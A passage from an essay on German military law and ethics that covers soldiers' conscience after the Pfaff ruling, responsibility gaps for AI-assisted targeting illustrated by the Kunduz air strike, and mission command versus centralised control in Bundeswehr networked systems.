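Military lawyers objected to basing a claim of conscience on legal doubts. Hebeler cites two articles in the *Neue Zeitschrift für Wehrrecht*, a military law journal. In one, Dau saw only legal doubts in Pfaff's case and no credible conflict of conscience. In the other, Schafranek strongly criticized treating the moral importance of law as a basis for conscience, and argued that the forces' ability to function should prevail if a refusal substantially impaired it. Reinhard Müller of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* thought the court had extended the right to refuse from obvious crimes to anything that might even indirectly help a war the soldier did not believe in, according to The Week's *A soldier’s right to disobey*.

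Hebeler agrees with the acquittal but thinks the judgment is far too long, the pages on Iraq are misplaced and the use of article 65a is barely justified. He also thinks the judgment is less radical than it looked. In his view, Pfaff won because of bad personnel management. His superiors could have discussed his worries properly or moved him to another post, and apparently nobody checked whether a transfer was possible. I find this persuasive as an explanation of the result, but it leaves open what would have happened if every other post had also supported the war.

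The defence ministry went further than these critics in internal guidance to its legal advisers and law teachers. The Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) quotes and attacks this guidance. The ministry denied that Pfaff had made a genuine decision of conscience and suggested that other decisions with a political background should be judged similarly. It required some degree of probability, not just a possibility, that the soldier's work would have consequences he could not bear. It also insisted that the forces' ability to function has constitutional rank and can limit freedom of conscience. Its milder practical advice was that superiors should talk to the soldier and calm things down, and that soldiers should speak up early.

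The ministry could not overturn the judgment, but it issued guidance on how superiors should read it. The courts have added little on the refusal of single orders for reasons of conscience. In 2025 the same bench upheld the dismissal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to have a COVID-19 vaccination and had made unconstitutional statements. The provisions listed at the head of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (2025) include the right to bodily integrity but not article 4. The case shows that persistent refusal can lead to dismissal, but it neither confirms nor narrows the Pfaff ruling.

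### What conscience needs in order to work

The duties that the court imposed on Pfaff's superiors suggest that a soldier needs to know what he is contributing to so that he can judge it. He also needs time to notice a conflict with his conscience, test it and tell someone. And he must be able to stop without heroic courage, which for Pfaff meant being able to do other work.

Baudissin put the need for knowledge more strongly, demanding that soldiers face situations that challenge their responsibility and experience the consequences of acting and not acting. Wolfgang Koch quotes this demand in *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the closing essay of a volume on the Bundeswehr and digital technology. It is among the passages from the Bundeswehr's founding texts that appear most often in that volume. Koch concludes that soldiers whose obedience is guided by conscience have to confront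 the new power that AI gives them. Three jobs show how difficult that can be.

Lieutenant Adler labels training images by drawing boxes around vehicles in drone pictures and marking each one "launcher", "lorry" or "other". She has weeks to think and can talk to a chaplain. But she may not know whether her labels will train a search tool for analysts or a drone that attacks by itself, or in which war it will be used. Her case is close to Pfaff's, and under the 2005 ruling her superiors would have to tell her whatever they know about the system. Under the ministry's guidance, she would also have to show that the use she fears is reasonably probable, which is hard to do for a model that might go into five different products. She can stop, and the Bundeswehr can easily find her another task. Someone else will then do the labelling, and the thousands of boxes she has already drawn will stay in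 the training data.

Sergeant Yilmaz has moved to a brigade headquarters, where she approves target lists. She knows much more than Adler. Each entry gives a place, a type of target and an estimate of the people nearby, and she knows that an approved entry may lead to deaths within hours. With sixty entries in a six-hour shift, she has six minutes for each. If better software finds 240 targets, she has ninety seconds. She can strike an entry off, but she has a real choice only if nobody quietly restores it and her commander does not count her rejections against her. She might also object to the pace, because she thinks it wrong to approve a person's death without looking properly. If she experiences this as an absolute duty, her objection fits the courts' formula just as well as an objection to a particular target would. Her commander could respond by shortening the list or adding a second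 analyst.

Behrens now supervises six drones, each of which needs his approval to attack. If each sends a request every two minutes, he has twenty seconds per request and no time for anything else. Of the three, he is the closest to the act and has the most effective way of stopping it: if he presses "reject", the drone does not dive. But he could not give a court the kind of evidence that Pfaff gave, since he cannot have discussed with a chaplain a farmyard he first saw eight seconds ago. The duty to raise a conflict early also fits him badly, because he can hardly report one before it arises. The Humanistische Union criticises the ministry's guidance on this point, arguing that decisions of conscience can come suddenly.

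The Bundeswehr gives a partial answer in its handbook on Innere Führung, where it advises soldiers to practise using ethical criteria before a deployment so that they can decide quickly and safely in a moral crisis. Behrens could decide beforehand that he will not approve a strike where he sees signs of a family, and tell Meinert so before the shift. Meinert could then give him other work or change the order. Such practice saves time at the screen, but it cannot supply what is missing from the picture, so Behrens must still see the washing to act on his decision.

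The handbook also describes moral injury, the harm people suffer when events shatter their deepest moral convictions. It lists learning of such an event indirectly as a possible cause. So Adler may be at risk too if, two years later, she recognises her own category "launcher" in a report about a burnt-out farm trailer, when it is too late to change her decision.

### Can conscience have a place in an army at war?

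A commander might object that conscience is too private to build an army on. Two operators can look at the same farmyard and decide differently, and neither can prove the other wrong. Meinert cannot plan the defence of a bridge around what six corporals may feel when the order comes. The ministry borrowed an older argument that the Constitutional Court had made about civil servants, that the state could not function if they could escape instructions merely by invoking conscience. The court's refusal to judge whether a decision is right strengthens the objection, because it protects both the scrupulous soldier and one who has sincerely persuaded himself that resisting the invader is evil.

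Defenders of the doctrine can answer that conscience only excuses a particular person from taking part. Parliament and the government still decide on the mission, commanders still give the orders, and the law limits both. To respect Pfaff's conscience, the Bundeswehr would have had to find another job for one major. Conscience may release Behrens from an order to strike, but it cannot authorise him to attack a target that Meinert or the law has put off limits. The judges in the 2005 case also held that freedom of conscience does not entitle anyone to live entirely by a law of their own.

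This describes the law well, but the Bundeswehr's teaching is less consistent. The handbook lists refusing an order for reasons of conscience among the freedoms that show how far the forces trust their soldiers. However, its chapter on duty describes conscience as the measure of whether people do what reason and morality require, and instructs superiors to appeal to it so that the compulsion to obey comes from within. A superior who succeeds completely with this humane method of command will face fewer refusals, even in some cases where soldiers ought to refuse. In *Gewissen und moderne Kriegführung* (2014), Jürgen Rose, a critical officer, instead thinks that soldiers ordered to go to war must each answer for themselves how they may, should or must act.

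Even as a limit, conscience depends on how a headquarters handles a refusal. Commanders can tolerate a few refusals if they have other people to do the work, and networked software makes such people easy to find. Suppose that when Behrens rejects a strike, the system passes the request to a second operator and then to a third, without telling them about the earlier rejections. If each of them would reject this doubtful strike half the time, independently of the others, all three will reject it only once in eight times. Behrens has taken no part in the strike, but the family is safe only if the other two also refuse. If his rejection instead put the strike on hold, Meinert, as commander, would have to hear his reason before anyone else could carry it out.

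## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

Suppose the second or third operator approves the strike that Behrens rejected, and the drone kills the family at the farm. Their relatives ask who is responsible. They could be asking about blame, guilt, supervision or compensation, and an answer that is true for one can be false for the others.

### Four senses of responsibility

Moral blame falls on someone who did wrong without a good excuse. An operator who approved the strike without looking at the picture deserves blame, whether or not he broke a law, but one who looked as carefully as twenty seconds allowed probably does not.

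Criminal guilt is narrower than blame, because a court needs a statute, proof and usually intent. The war crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires that the attacker was certain of that harm, so a careless officer can deserve blame without being a war criminal.

Section 10 of the Soldiers Act also requires every superior to supervise his subordinates. Under the Code of Crimes against International Law, a commander who fails to stop a subordinate from committing a war crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate. One who supervises badly commits a lesser offence if he could have foreseen and prevented the crime. This liability, known as command responsibility, applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which a drone cannot do. Meinert answers for his own order to launch the drone, but a court could not convict him under these provisions of failing to supervise it.

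Under international law, Germany is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if no soldier is found guilty. This responsibility does not cover civilian deaths in a lawful attack.

Under Innere Führung, people bear two of these four kinds of responsibility and may not pass them on: the moral responsibility of whoever acts, and the superior's responsibility for orders and supervision. Koch notes in *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen?* (2022), a collection by Färber, Singer and colleagues, that the Bundeswehr's general concept of 2018 counts the personal responsibility of military decision-makers among the defining features of military leadership. Koch also quotes Baudissin's remark of 1954 that highly technical combat requires people at many lower levels to see and carry responsibility. Criminal guilt is just as personal, but that follows from criminal law.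 The state's liability is largely financial, and a state can recover money from a manufacturer.

Meinert can hand the search for launchers to Yilmaz or to software, but he still answers for that choice and for how he checks the results. He is not necessarily to blame for every mistake the software makes. Official promises that "a human remains responsible" tend to blur this distinction.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

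Some philosophers think that with certain machines nobody would be to blame at all. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the argument while working at the University of Kassel's computing centre:

1. People traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if the maker or operator can control the machine, and so can predict its behaviour.
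3. With machines that learn and act on their own, neither can do so, even in principle.
4. So neither is morally responsible or liable for what such a machine does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. In such a gap, a machine can cause a wrong for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

The second step is plausible for blame but weak for liability. German law generally makes an animal's keeper pay for the damage it does, even if the keeper is not at fault. Katharina Kaesling, a law professor writing in the collection by Färber and colleagues, recalls that Germany's former supreme court justified this rule by the unpredictable energy of animals. She asks whether AI carries a comparable danger. If it does, its unpredictability is a reason to make the keeper pay, which is the opposite of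 what Matthias inferred. Matthias now stresses power more than prediction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore every rule.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons, though bad ones. His argument runs as follows:

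1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Without that, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives never learn who killed and why.
2. Isolated accidents aside, an army must not use a weapon whose nature typically leaves nobody responsible.
3. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. A machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and they may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets.
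4. The commander is not responsible, because the orders he gives do not determine what the machine chooses.
5. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Using such machines in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He thinks it is unfair to the dead if no one answers for killing them. An army could blame the commander anyway, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair to the commander instead.

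The argument depends most on its fourth step, which applies only to a machine that really chooses. Sparrow accepts that commanders answer for existing autonomous weapons much as they do for artillery shells that land off target. The BMVg describes AI in its 2026 AI concept as data processing without consciousness or intention. If that is right, Meinert answers for launching his drone as he would for opening fire with a gun. Sparrow's more modest example, a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe, fits German plans better. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the marking is wrong, and Yilmaz could ask the same about her screen.

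### Replies to the argument

Those who hold the commander responsible say he is to blame for taking the risk, even if he could not foresee the particular death. If Meinert knew that nobody had tested the drone near farms, he should not have sent it to one. This reply covers reckless and careless launches but not a careful launch that goes wrong. To cover that case too, Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer could agree in advance to answer for a machine's acts, in return for the prestige of the post. Such an agreement could settle who resigns or pays. It is harder to see how agreeing in advance could make him morally to blame for an act he neither chose nor foresaw.

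Verena Nitsch and Frank Flemisch, who study how people work with machines, invoke Innere Führung to object to such arrangements. In the collection by Färber and colleagues, they call it ethically inappropriate, and very damaging to trust, to make people responsible without giving them enough autonomy, ability or authority. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

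Another reply divides the responsibility. Sparrow looks for one person who answers for the whole wrong, but developers may have skipped a test, officials may have bought the system anyway, and Meinert may have drawn his box too large. The BMVg warns of a "break in responsibility" (translated) when outside companies make design decisions, and wants to prevent it by validating what it buys against NATO's principles. Sharing responsibility works if each person can see which part is theirs. Otherwise, ten people may each have been slightly careless, and a prosecutor cannot combine ten small faults into a crime.

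Other philosophers doubt that there is a special problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be bad. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle and finds an incoherent assumption in Sparrow's argument. One can also reject his first step and hold that respect for the enemy requires a fair distribution of risk, not a responsible person for each death. Armies have also long used weapons that leave nobody answering for particular deaths. Sparrow agrees that this is true of anti-personnel mines, but considers it part of what is wrong with them.

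### The air strike near Kunduz

The best German evidence that such gaps are old is a case without any AI, described by the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021). On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents enlisted villagers to drain off fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, "Colonel K." in the judgment, commanded the base and had been warned that insurgents planned to attack it with vehicles full of explosives.

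Video from an aircraft showed the tankers and many people, but not who they were. An Afghan informant reported that they were all insurgents. A captain passed on Klein's questions to him through an interpreter, in at least seven calls. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, the international force's headquarters offered a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although they were not. Two American jets arrived, and their pilots suggested flying low over the sandbank to scatter the people. Klein refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers. They dropped two bombs at 1.49 a.m. on 4 September.

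The bombs killed Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many others died. The Federal Prosecutor General thought it probable that the strike had killed or injured about fifty people, most of them Taliban. But the government paid 5,000 dollars each for 91 dead and eleven injured people, without accepting a legal duty to do so. Chantal Meloni, who had advised Hanan in the case, writes in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* (2021) of around a hundred civilians killed and injured.

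The prosecutor closed the criminal investigation on 16 April 2010. He believed Klein's statement that he had expected no civilians, because it was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, the informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and his report matched the video. The prosecutor found no war crime, because Klein had not been certain that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and no murder, because international law permitted the attack. He added that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing the fighters. He considered possible breaches of the international force's own rules of engagement irrelevant, since those rules were stricter than the law.

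Hanan tried to force a prosecution. The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal dismissed his motion in 2011 because the motion did not discuss enough of the evidence, including evidence in Klein's favour. The Federal Constitutional Court refused his complaint in 2015. It saw nothing arbitrary in the prosecutor's finding and thought more eyewitnesses would not have changed that finding, since the difficulty was proving what Klein had known for certain.

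In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to its press release, which Blätter printed as *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The court ruled on Germany's investigation of the Kunduz strike, not on the strike. Germany had to investigate because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes, and because international humanitarian law and German law required it to. The court found the investigation adequate. Kalika Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, finds that conclusion unconvincing but thinks the ruling on jurisdiction could extend the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights.

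Relatives also sued the state for damages. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that Germany's law on official liability does not apply to Bundeswehr operations abroad, and that Klein had not breached his duties in any case. The Bundeswehr found no disciplinary offence and later promoted him to general.

So no court found anyone guilty and the state owed nothing. Moral blame also depends on how Klein came to believe what he did. He asked about civilians repeatedly and chose smaller bombs than the pilots recommended. But he reported a contact with the enemy that had not happened, and he turned down a low pass that might have prompted two boys to go home. The prosecutor answered that a warning might have let the fighters escape. That is a military reason for turning down the pass, but a person can still be morally to blame for a choice made for military reasons.

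### The same night with software

In a hypothetical case that is otherwise the same, software analyses the video and labels the people on the sandbank as fighters, and Klein relies on this label instead of the informant.

Klein's criminal guilt would hardly change, because it would still depend on what he expected. Some of the blame would move to others. The prosecutor noted that the pilots could not have told Taliban from civilians by their clothes. Software analysing the same video would have to go by behaviour, and villagers draining a stolen tanker behave much like insurgents draining one. Whoever cleared the software for judging crowds would share the blame, and so would Klein if he never asked what the label was based on. His duty to supervise would extend to the staff who use the software. If a sergeant had knowingly labelled villagers as fighters, Klein might have answered for failing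 to stop a crime, but if software mislabelled them, there would be no subordinate's crime to stop. The state would have less excuse than it had with the informant, since it would have tested and bought the source of the mistake.

Now the label comes with a figure of 95 per cent. Such figures are realistic; Tassilo Singer, in the collection by Färber and colleagues, gives the example of a display that identifies a warship with 84 per cent. If the figure means that each person in a crowd of 100 has a 95 per cent probability of being a fighter, about five of them are not fighters. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are fighters is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If it instead means that the gathering as a whole is a Taliban operation, it may be correct, but Klein would learn nothing from it about the villagers there.

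If Klein understood the figure in the first way, he could no longer say that he expected no civilian deaths. He would probably still escape conviction, given the prosecutor's view of several dozen such deaths, but morally he would have to justify a risk he knew about. If he took 95 per cent to mean "practically certain" because nobody had taught him otherwise, more of the blame would belong to those who trained him and designed the display. His superiors' duty would include telling him what the figure meant and when it was too low to act on. The state's position would change most, because the BMVg requires officials to set accepted error tolerances for AI systems, and the state would therefore have decided in advance how many such mistakes to tolerate. That is a good reason for it to compensate the victims regardless of fault, as the keeper of an animal must, although current law does not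 require this after a lawful strike.

In the final case, nobody can reconstruct why the software labelled these people as fighters. The BMVg wants to rule this out. Its concept requires unalterable logs of inputs, system changes and outputs, references for every version of a model, and a complete record of decision paths in safety-critical uses. The ministry also wants results that users can understand and courts can review. With good logs, investigators could run the software again and get the same label, but they might still not learn what in the picture had produced it.

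Prosecutors could judge Klein as before, by what he knew and believed. They would find it much harder to prove that a developer had been negligent, and doubts count in favour of the accused. Morally, the opacity would count against those who put the software into service, and against Klein if he knew about it. His superiors would have failed in their duty if they had let officers rely on results that nobody could check. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the German investigation partly because it had established the facts thoroughly and reliably. A state that cannot explain its own targeting software might fail that test, though no court has yet said so.

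Even good records may not reach the relatives. The BMVg limits transparency to those who need to know. Hanan saw only the unclassified parts of the file, and the Düsseldorf court faulted him for discussing too little of the evidence. The court said it had allowed for his limited access. A father who had to argue about a classified model and its secret test data would be worse off.

### A "person or system component"

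Members of parliament from the AfD, the largest opposition party, asked the government who is responsible under international law if an autonomous system attacks civilian targets because of a software error, whether the law is clear enough, and who would be liable. The Bundesregierung's reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie, Drohnen und Loitering* (2026), appeared on 1 April as printed paper 21/5169. Under question 4, the government states that a legal assessment is possible only in a specific case. It then refers to its answer to question 2, where it assures the members that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement.

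The first part is correct for criminal guilt, as Kunduz shows, but evasive about the state, because the general rule that a state answers for its armed forces' violations does not depend on the case. The reference to question 2 does not answer the members, who had asked what happens when something goes wrong. The ministry that drafted the reply could have said more. Its AI concept, which took effect eight days later, lists among the conditions of human control that people bear responsibility for the decision to use a weapon with autonomous functions and for any violations of humanitarian law committed with it.

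In the same concept, however, the BMVg requires a clearly named responsible "person or system component" (translated) for every decision. The requirement appears in a passage on documentation, so it may have a technical meaning. Engineers often call part of a program responsible for an output when they mean that it produced the output. Read that way, the rule is useful because investigators need to know whether an error came from the camera, the model that recognises people or the map.

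As written, however, the "or" lets officials name a component instead of a person. Nobody can blame a component, put it on trial or punish it. *The Gradient's Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the problem as the lack of an appropriate subject of punishment. The rule also fits badly with the rest of the concept, according to which AI has no intentions, its use must conform to Innere Führung, and leaders should be trained to permit AI, limit it and answer for it.

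In the altered Kunduz case, officials could follow the rule to the letter by naming Klein as responsible for the decision to bomb and the recognition model as responsible for the decision that the people were fighters. The model's decision would have largely determined Klein's, yet no human being would answer for it. Replacing "or" with "and" would close that loophole, because each component would then have a person who answers for its use. To avoid making that person a crumple zone, the ministry would have to choose someone with the knowledge and authority to say no. For the model used at the sandbank, that would be the official who accepted 95 per cent as good enough for a crowd at night.

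## Mission command and central control in networked command systems

A person who is responsible for a decision needs the freedom to make it. In the Bundeswehr, mission command (Auftragstaktik or Führen mit Auftrag in German) provides that freedom. Networked command systems could take it away, because a general who sees what a squad sees can also tell it what to do, but they could also increase it, because a squad with its own drones and software depends less on headquarters.

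### What mission command is

In its handbook on Innere Führung, the Bundeswehr describes a mission as an order that sets a goal for a certain time and area and states the intent behind it. The superior also provides the means and sets any limits. The subordinate mostly decides how to reach the goal. Superiors order details only to coordinate units working towards the same goal, or where outside constraints require it.

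Suppose Lieutenant Colonel Meinert gives such an order to Staff Sergeant Lorenz, who leads a squad of eight near the bridge. Lorenz has to stop rocket launchers from firing on the road until dawn, so that trucks and refugees can keep crossing. He gets one reconnaissance drone and two explosive drones, and he must ask permission before striking within 200 metres of an inhabited house. He decides where to hide, where to search and when to attack.

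At three in the morning the launchers leave and enemy infantry approach the bridge. Lorenz cannot reach Meinert. The purpose of his outdated order still applies, so he turns his drones on the infantry and reports when he can. The Bundeswehr expects this of him. Its handbook says that merely carrying out orders is not enough when the situation demands more, and that a wrong decision is better than none. It also warns soldiers not to confuse independence with high-handedness. Lorenz would be high-handed if he chased the launchers for ten kilometres because he wanted to destroy one. The 200-metre limit still binds him, because the infantry's arrival has not made it obsolete.

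Innere Führung needs mission command because people can answer only for what they had some power to decide. If headquarters tells a soldier where to fly, when to turn and when to attack, he can hardly be blamed for anything except failing to refuse. Lorenz has to answer for his choice of target, his timing and his reading of Meinert's intent. The Bundeswehr's regulation on Innere Führung requires superiors to use mission command.

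Mission command alone does not make a soldier a citizen in uniform. Prussian officers developed it long before Germany was a democracy, and the Wehrmacht practised it. The handbook acknowledges that many German soldiers in the Second World War proved very resilient in military matters but often failed morally. An officer who is free to choose his methods can choose criminal ones, so the values that guide him have to come from the rest of the doctrine.

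German law requires superiors to supervise even under mission command, which many people take to mean that a superior hands over a task and then stays away. Meinert should visit Lorenz, check that he has understood the intent and find out whether he has enough time and equipment, but should not take over. The handbook advises higher superiors to override a local leader only when they must, for example for safety, and warns that bypassing the levels in between can demotivate people. It allows mistakes unless they needlessly endanger the mission or soldiers' lives.

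Live video makes it harder to supervise without taking over. Meinert can watch Lorenz on screen as part of his duty, but with a single sentence over the radio he can start steering him, which is usually not his job.

### The German systems in late 2026

The army is building its network piece by piece. The programme for digitalising land-based operations, D-LBO, is meant to give vehicles and command posts digital radios and common command software, so that a tank crew and a brigade staff can see the same map. The radios did badly in trials with troops in 2025. In CPM Defence Network's *Software als entscheidender Teil der Gefechtsführung* (2026), Marc Simon of BWI, the Bundeswehr's IT company, describes a private cloud that will carry data, AI models and software from the data centre to the area of operations. In August 2026 BWI was still doing the preparatory work for this kind of software-based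 defence.

The AI-supported systems go first to Armoured Brigade 45, whose 5,000 soldiers Germany will station permanently in Lithuania by the end of 2027. One of the systems is Uranos KI, a reconnaissance network for watching large areas. *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, which relays reporting by the business daily Handelsblatt, describes it as a digital command post. It uses algorithms to turn data from radars, drones, cameras and satellites into a current picture of the situation. The network's estimated cost is about 170 million euros.

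Two teams are competing for Uranos KI: Airbus with the drone maker Quantum Systems, and the software company Helsing with ARX Robotics, which builds ground robots. Each team delivers four complete systems, and the Bundeswehr will test them side by side for several years before choosing one, according to osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*. heise's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* reported an earlier plan to give the brigade the winning system as early as 2026, but the schedule has since become less definite. *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027* reports that the Bundeswehr is still testing both, and DSEI, a London arms fair, puts the first usable capability between 2026 and 2028.

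A separate project, the reconnaissance and strike network (AWV), adds weapons by connecting search drones with loitering munitions. Spartanat's *Test of an AI powered drone network* (2026) reports that the army wants Brigade 45 to have a working version in 2027.

The most ambitious ideas are the "combat cloud" and the "kill web". Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber and information forces, discussed both in *Cyber-Inspekteur zu Combat Cloud, Kill Web und Bundeswehr-Satelliten* (Stache, 2026), an interview of 3 September 2026. In general military usage, a combat cloud is a shared pool of data that aircraft, vehicles and headquarters can use. A kill web lets any sensor pass a target to any suitable weapon, whereas older "kill chains" tied particular sensors to particular weapons. Neither idea settles who may use these connections to give orders.

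### Will decisions move up or down?

One prediction is that shared live data will move decisions up the chain of command. Colonel Klein did something similar near Kunduz when he used aircraft video to decide on a distant strike. With more cameras and better links, a general could direct every squad in a brigade this way, and software could assign the targets.

Bock and Schmarsow, two officers at the Bundeswehr's command and staff college, show how mission command might give way to central control without anyone intending it. In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, they insist on keeping mission command and think no other concept suits future operations as well. But they also imagine AI turning a commander's decision into a plan and sending it, adapted to each recipient, to the command system of everyone in the battle. The commander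 would still give the order, but AI would use the commander's guidance to prepare who does what, when, how, where and what for. Working out those details would no longer be the real act of leadership. In the fastest version they describe, the only delay between a report of the enemy and the hit is the shell's flight time.

Bock and Schmarsow deliberately leave the final decision to a human commander, but under mission command subordinates also decide much of how to carry out the mission. If software works this out for everyone, Meinert's staff save hours of drafting, but Lorenz may have nothing left to decide. Bock and Schmarsow also warn that a fully automated command process would be predictable, which is an argument against going that far. The same should hold for squads, since an enemy who has studied the software could guess where it will send them.

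The opposite prediction is that AI will decentralise command, partly because radio links are unreliable. A general cannot direct a squad he cannot reach, and both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily. Units that carry their own AI, on a drone or a tablet, can keep working when the link fails. Simon lists resilience through decentralisation among the benefits of software-based defence. AI could also help squads while the network is up. Metis' *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (2024), by researchers at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, describes a hypothetical infantry operation in which units get terrain data and reconnaissance results directly through the network instead of asking headquarters. A squad leader could ask the system which position offers the best cover for an attack.

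People who expect centralisation often assume that headquarters will see nearly everything. Daum calls the transparency of the battlefield an essential lesson of the war in Ukraine. In 2023, however, the staff of the Zentrum Innere Führung predicted in the foreword to the handbook that the battlefield would not be transparent, despite all the means of reconnaissance, and that confusion would grow. They may both be right. Drones can find most vehicles in open country, but video may not show who the people nearby are, as at Kunduz. A distant officer who can see every vehicle may feel qualified to make decisions about people he knows nothing about.

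### One launcher under two designs

The difference becomes clearer if Lorenz's night happens twice. In the central design, everything his drone sees goes to the brigade:

1. The brigade's software combines his video with radar and satellite data and recognises a launcher in a sunken lane.
2. It ranks the launcher third among the brigade's targets, behind an air-defence radar and a fuel dump.
3. It matches targets with weapons. A rocket battery 30 kilometres away gets the launcher, and one of Lorenz's explosive drones gets the radar.
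4. Brigadier General Ritter's staff check the list and Ritter approves it.
5. The software writes the orders, and Lorenz's tablet shows a launch time and a route.
6. The squad launches its drone and the battery fires. The software compares new pictures with old ones and removes both targets from the list.

Unlike Lorenz, Ritter knows that a helicopter will collect wounded soldiers at dawn and that the radar must therefore be attacked first. Only the brigade would notice if two squads attacked the same launcher. Mission command allows superiors to order details for such reasons. *German army to expand drone deployment* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the inspector of the army, considers the coordination of armoured and drone units to be of "paramount importance". Central assignment of scarce weapons can therefore be compatible with mission command.

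But an hour earlier a farmer told Lorenz that two families were sheltering in a culvert under the lane. His tablet has no place to enter this, and he may not learn that the battery is about to fire. Because someone else will carry out the strike, he cannot stop it by refusing.

In the local design, jamming has cut the squad off since midnight, and Lorenz works with what he has:

1. Software on the reconnaissance drone recognises the launcher and marks it on his tablet over a short-range link.
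2. No list arrives from the brigade. Lorenz judges the launcher by Meinert's intent and concludes that it matters, because it threatens the road.
3. He can attack with either of his two explosive drones, or wait.
4. He remembers the farmer and waits until the launcher leaves the lane. In the meantime it fires one salvo at the road.
5. He approves the attack. If the link drops during the dive, the drone carries on to the approved vehicle or turns away, depending on how he has set it.
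6. He cannot report the hit. The brigade may waste rockets on a launcher that is already burning, and nobody has attacked the radar.

Lorenz made the decision about the families himself and can explain it to Meinert the next day. Others suffered for it, perhaps a truck driver on the road and perhaps the wounded soldiers whose helicopter could not land.

Jamming moved the decision from Ritter to Lorenz, and if the short-range link fails as well, it can move the decision on to the drone. Metis gives the Russian example of a software update that lets the Lancet loitering munition select and attack targets automatically, which makes it immune to jamming on its final approach. The researchers think no NATO force would have certified it. "Pushing decisions down" is therefore mission command only when the decisions go to a sergeant, not when they bypass him and go to a machine.

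Central and local automation can also occur together. Software at the brigade could pick the target and the drone could find and strike it on its own, while Lorenz's squad carries the drone to its launch rail. His general would have an excellent overview and the weapon would be highly autonomous, but Lorenz would have almost nothing to decide.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Writers on military technology use two creatures from Greek myth to describe how people and machines can divide work. In a centaur team, named after the creature with a human head on a horse's body, people understand the situation, judge and decide, while machines contribute sensors, speed and force. In a minotaur team, named after the creature with a bull's head on a human body, the machine directs and people carry out its instructions. Metis adapts the contrast from Paul Scharre, who wrote about centaurs in 2016, and from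 Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who argued in 2023 that minotaur teams are the future.

The researchers' example of a centaur is a loitering munition that helps find a target and attacks it after someone who knows the situation has checked it critically. Their example of a minotaur is a system that produces targets and presents them under time pressure until its operator blindly approves one every few seconds or minutes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, turns a centaur into a minotaur. The researchers compare the minotaur to large automated warehouses, where people fetch and pack what an algorithm tells them to. They think the worst case would be machine-generated orders that send soldiers into danger.

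The Bundeswehr (2026) officially favours centaur teams. Its web page about ethical standards for AI promises that people will keep making the important decisions and that AI will support them. Whether a system fulfils that promise depends partly on a person's position in the command structure. In the central design, Ritter may well lead a centaur team at the brigade, with software that prepares options and a staff that questions them. In the squad, Lorenz receives a launch time and a route from the same software, so the network can be a minotaur at that level.

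A defender of the system could rightly answer that soldiers have always followed plans they had no part in making. A private who digs a trench where a lieutenant has pointed is hardly part of a minotaur, because the lieutenant chose the place and can explain why. If Ritter studied the list and understood why Lorenz's drone should go to the radar, Lorenz is following a general's order, though it arrives in an unusual form. But if Ritter approved the list without studying it, no one who understands the order has vouched for it.

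Metis offers three conditions that help tell these cases apart. Operators must understand how a system works and be able to foresee its effects. They must be able to take back control of the process at any time, and to answer legally and ethically for what follows. It adds that none of this requires remote control. A general who can explain the ranking, and has sometimes changed it, plausibly meets the conditions. Lorenz meets them only if he knows why he got his task and can send an objection back up.

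Machine direction is sometimes acceptable. A convoy can safely follow a timetable that nobody has questioned, and Metis itself expresses the hope that AI will correct for commanders' personal quirks and unconscious preferences. A squad under a vain general might be safer following the software's plan. Machine direction is objectionable when people are directed without their understanding and the order risks their lives or someone else's.

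### Evidence from exercises

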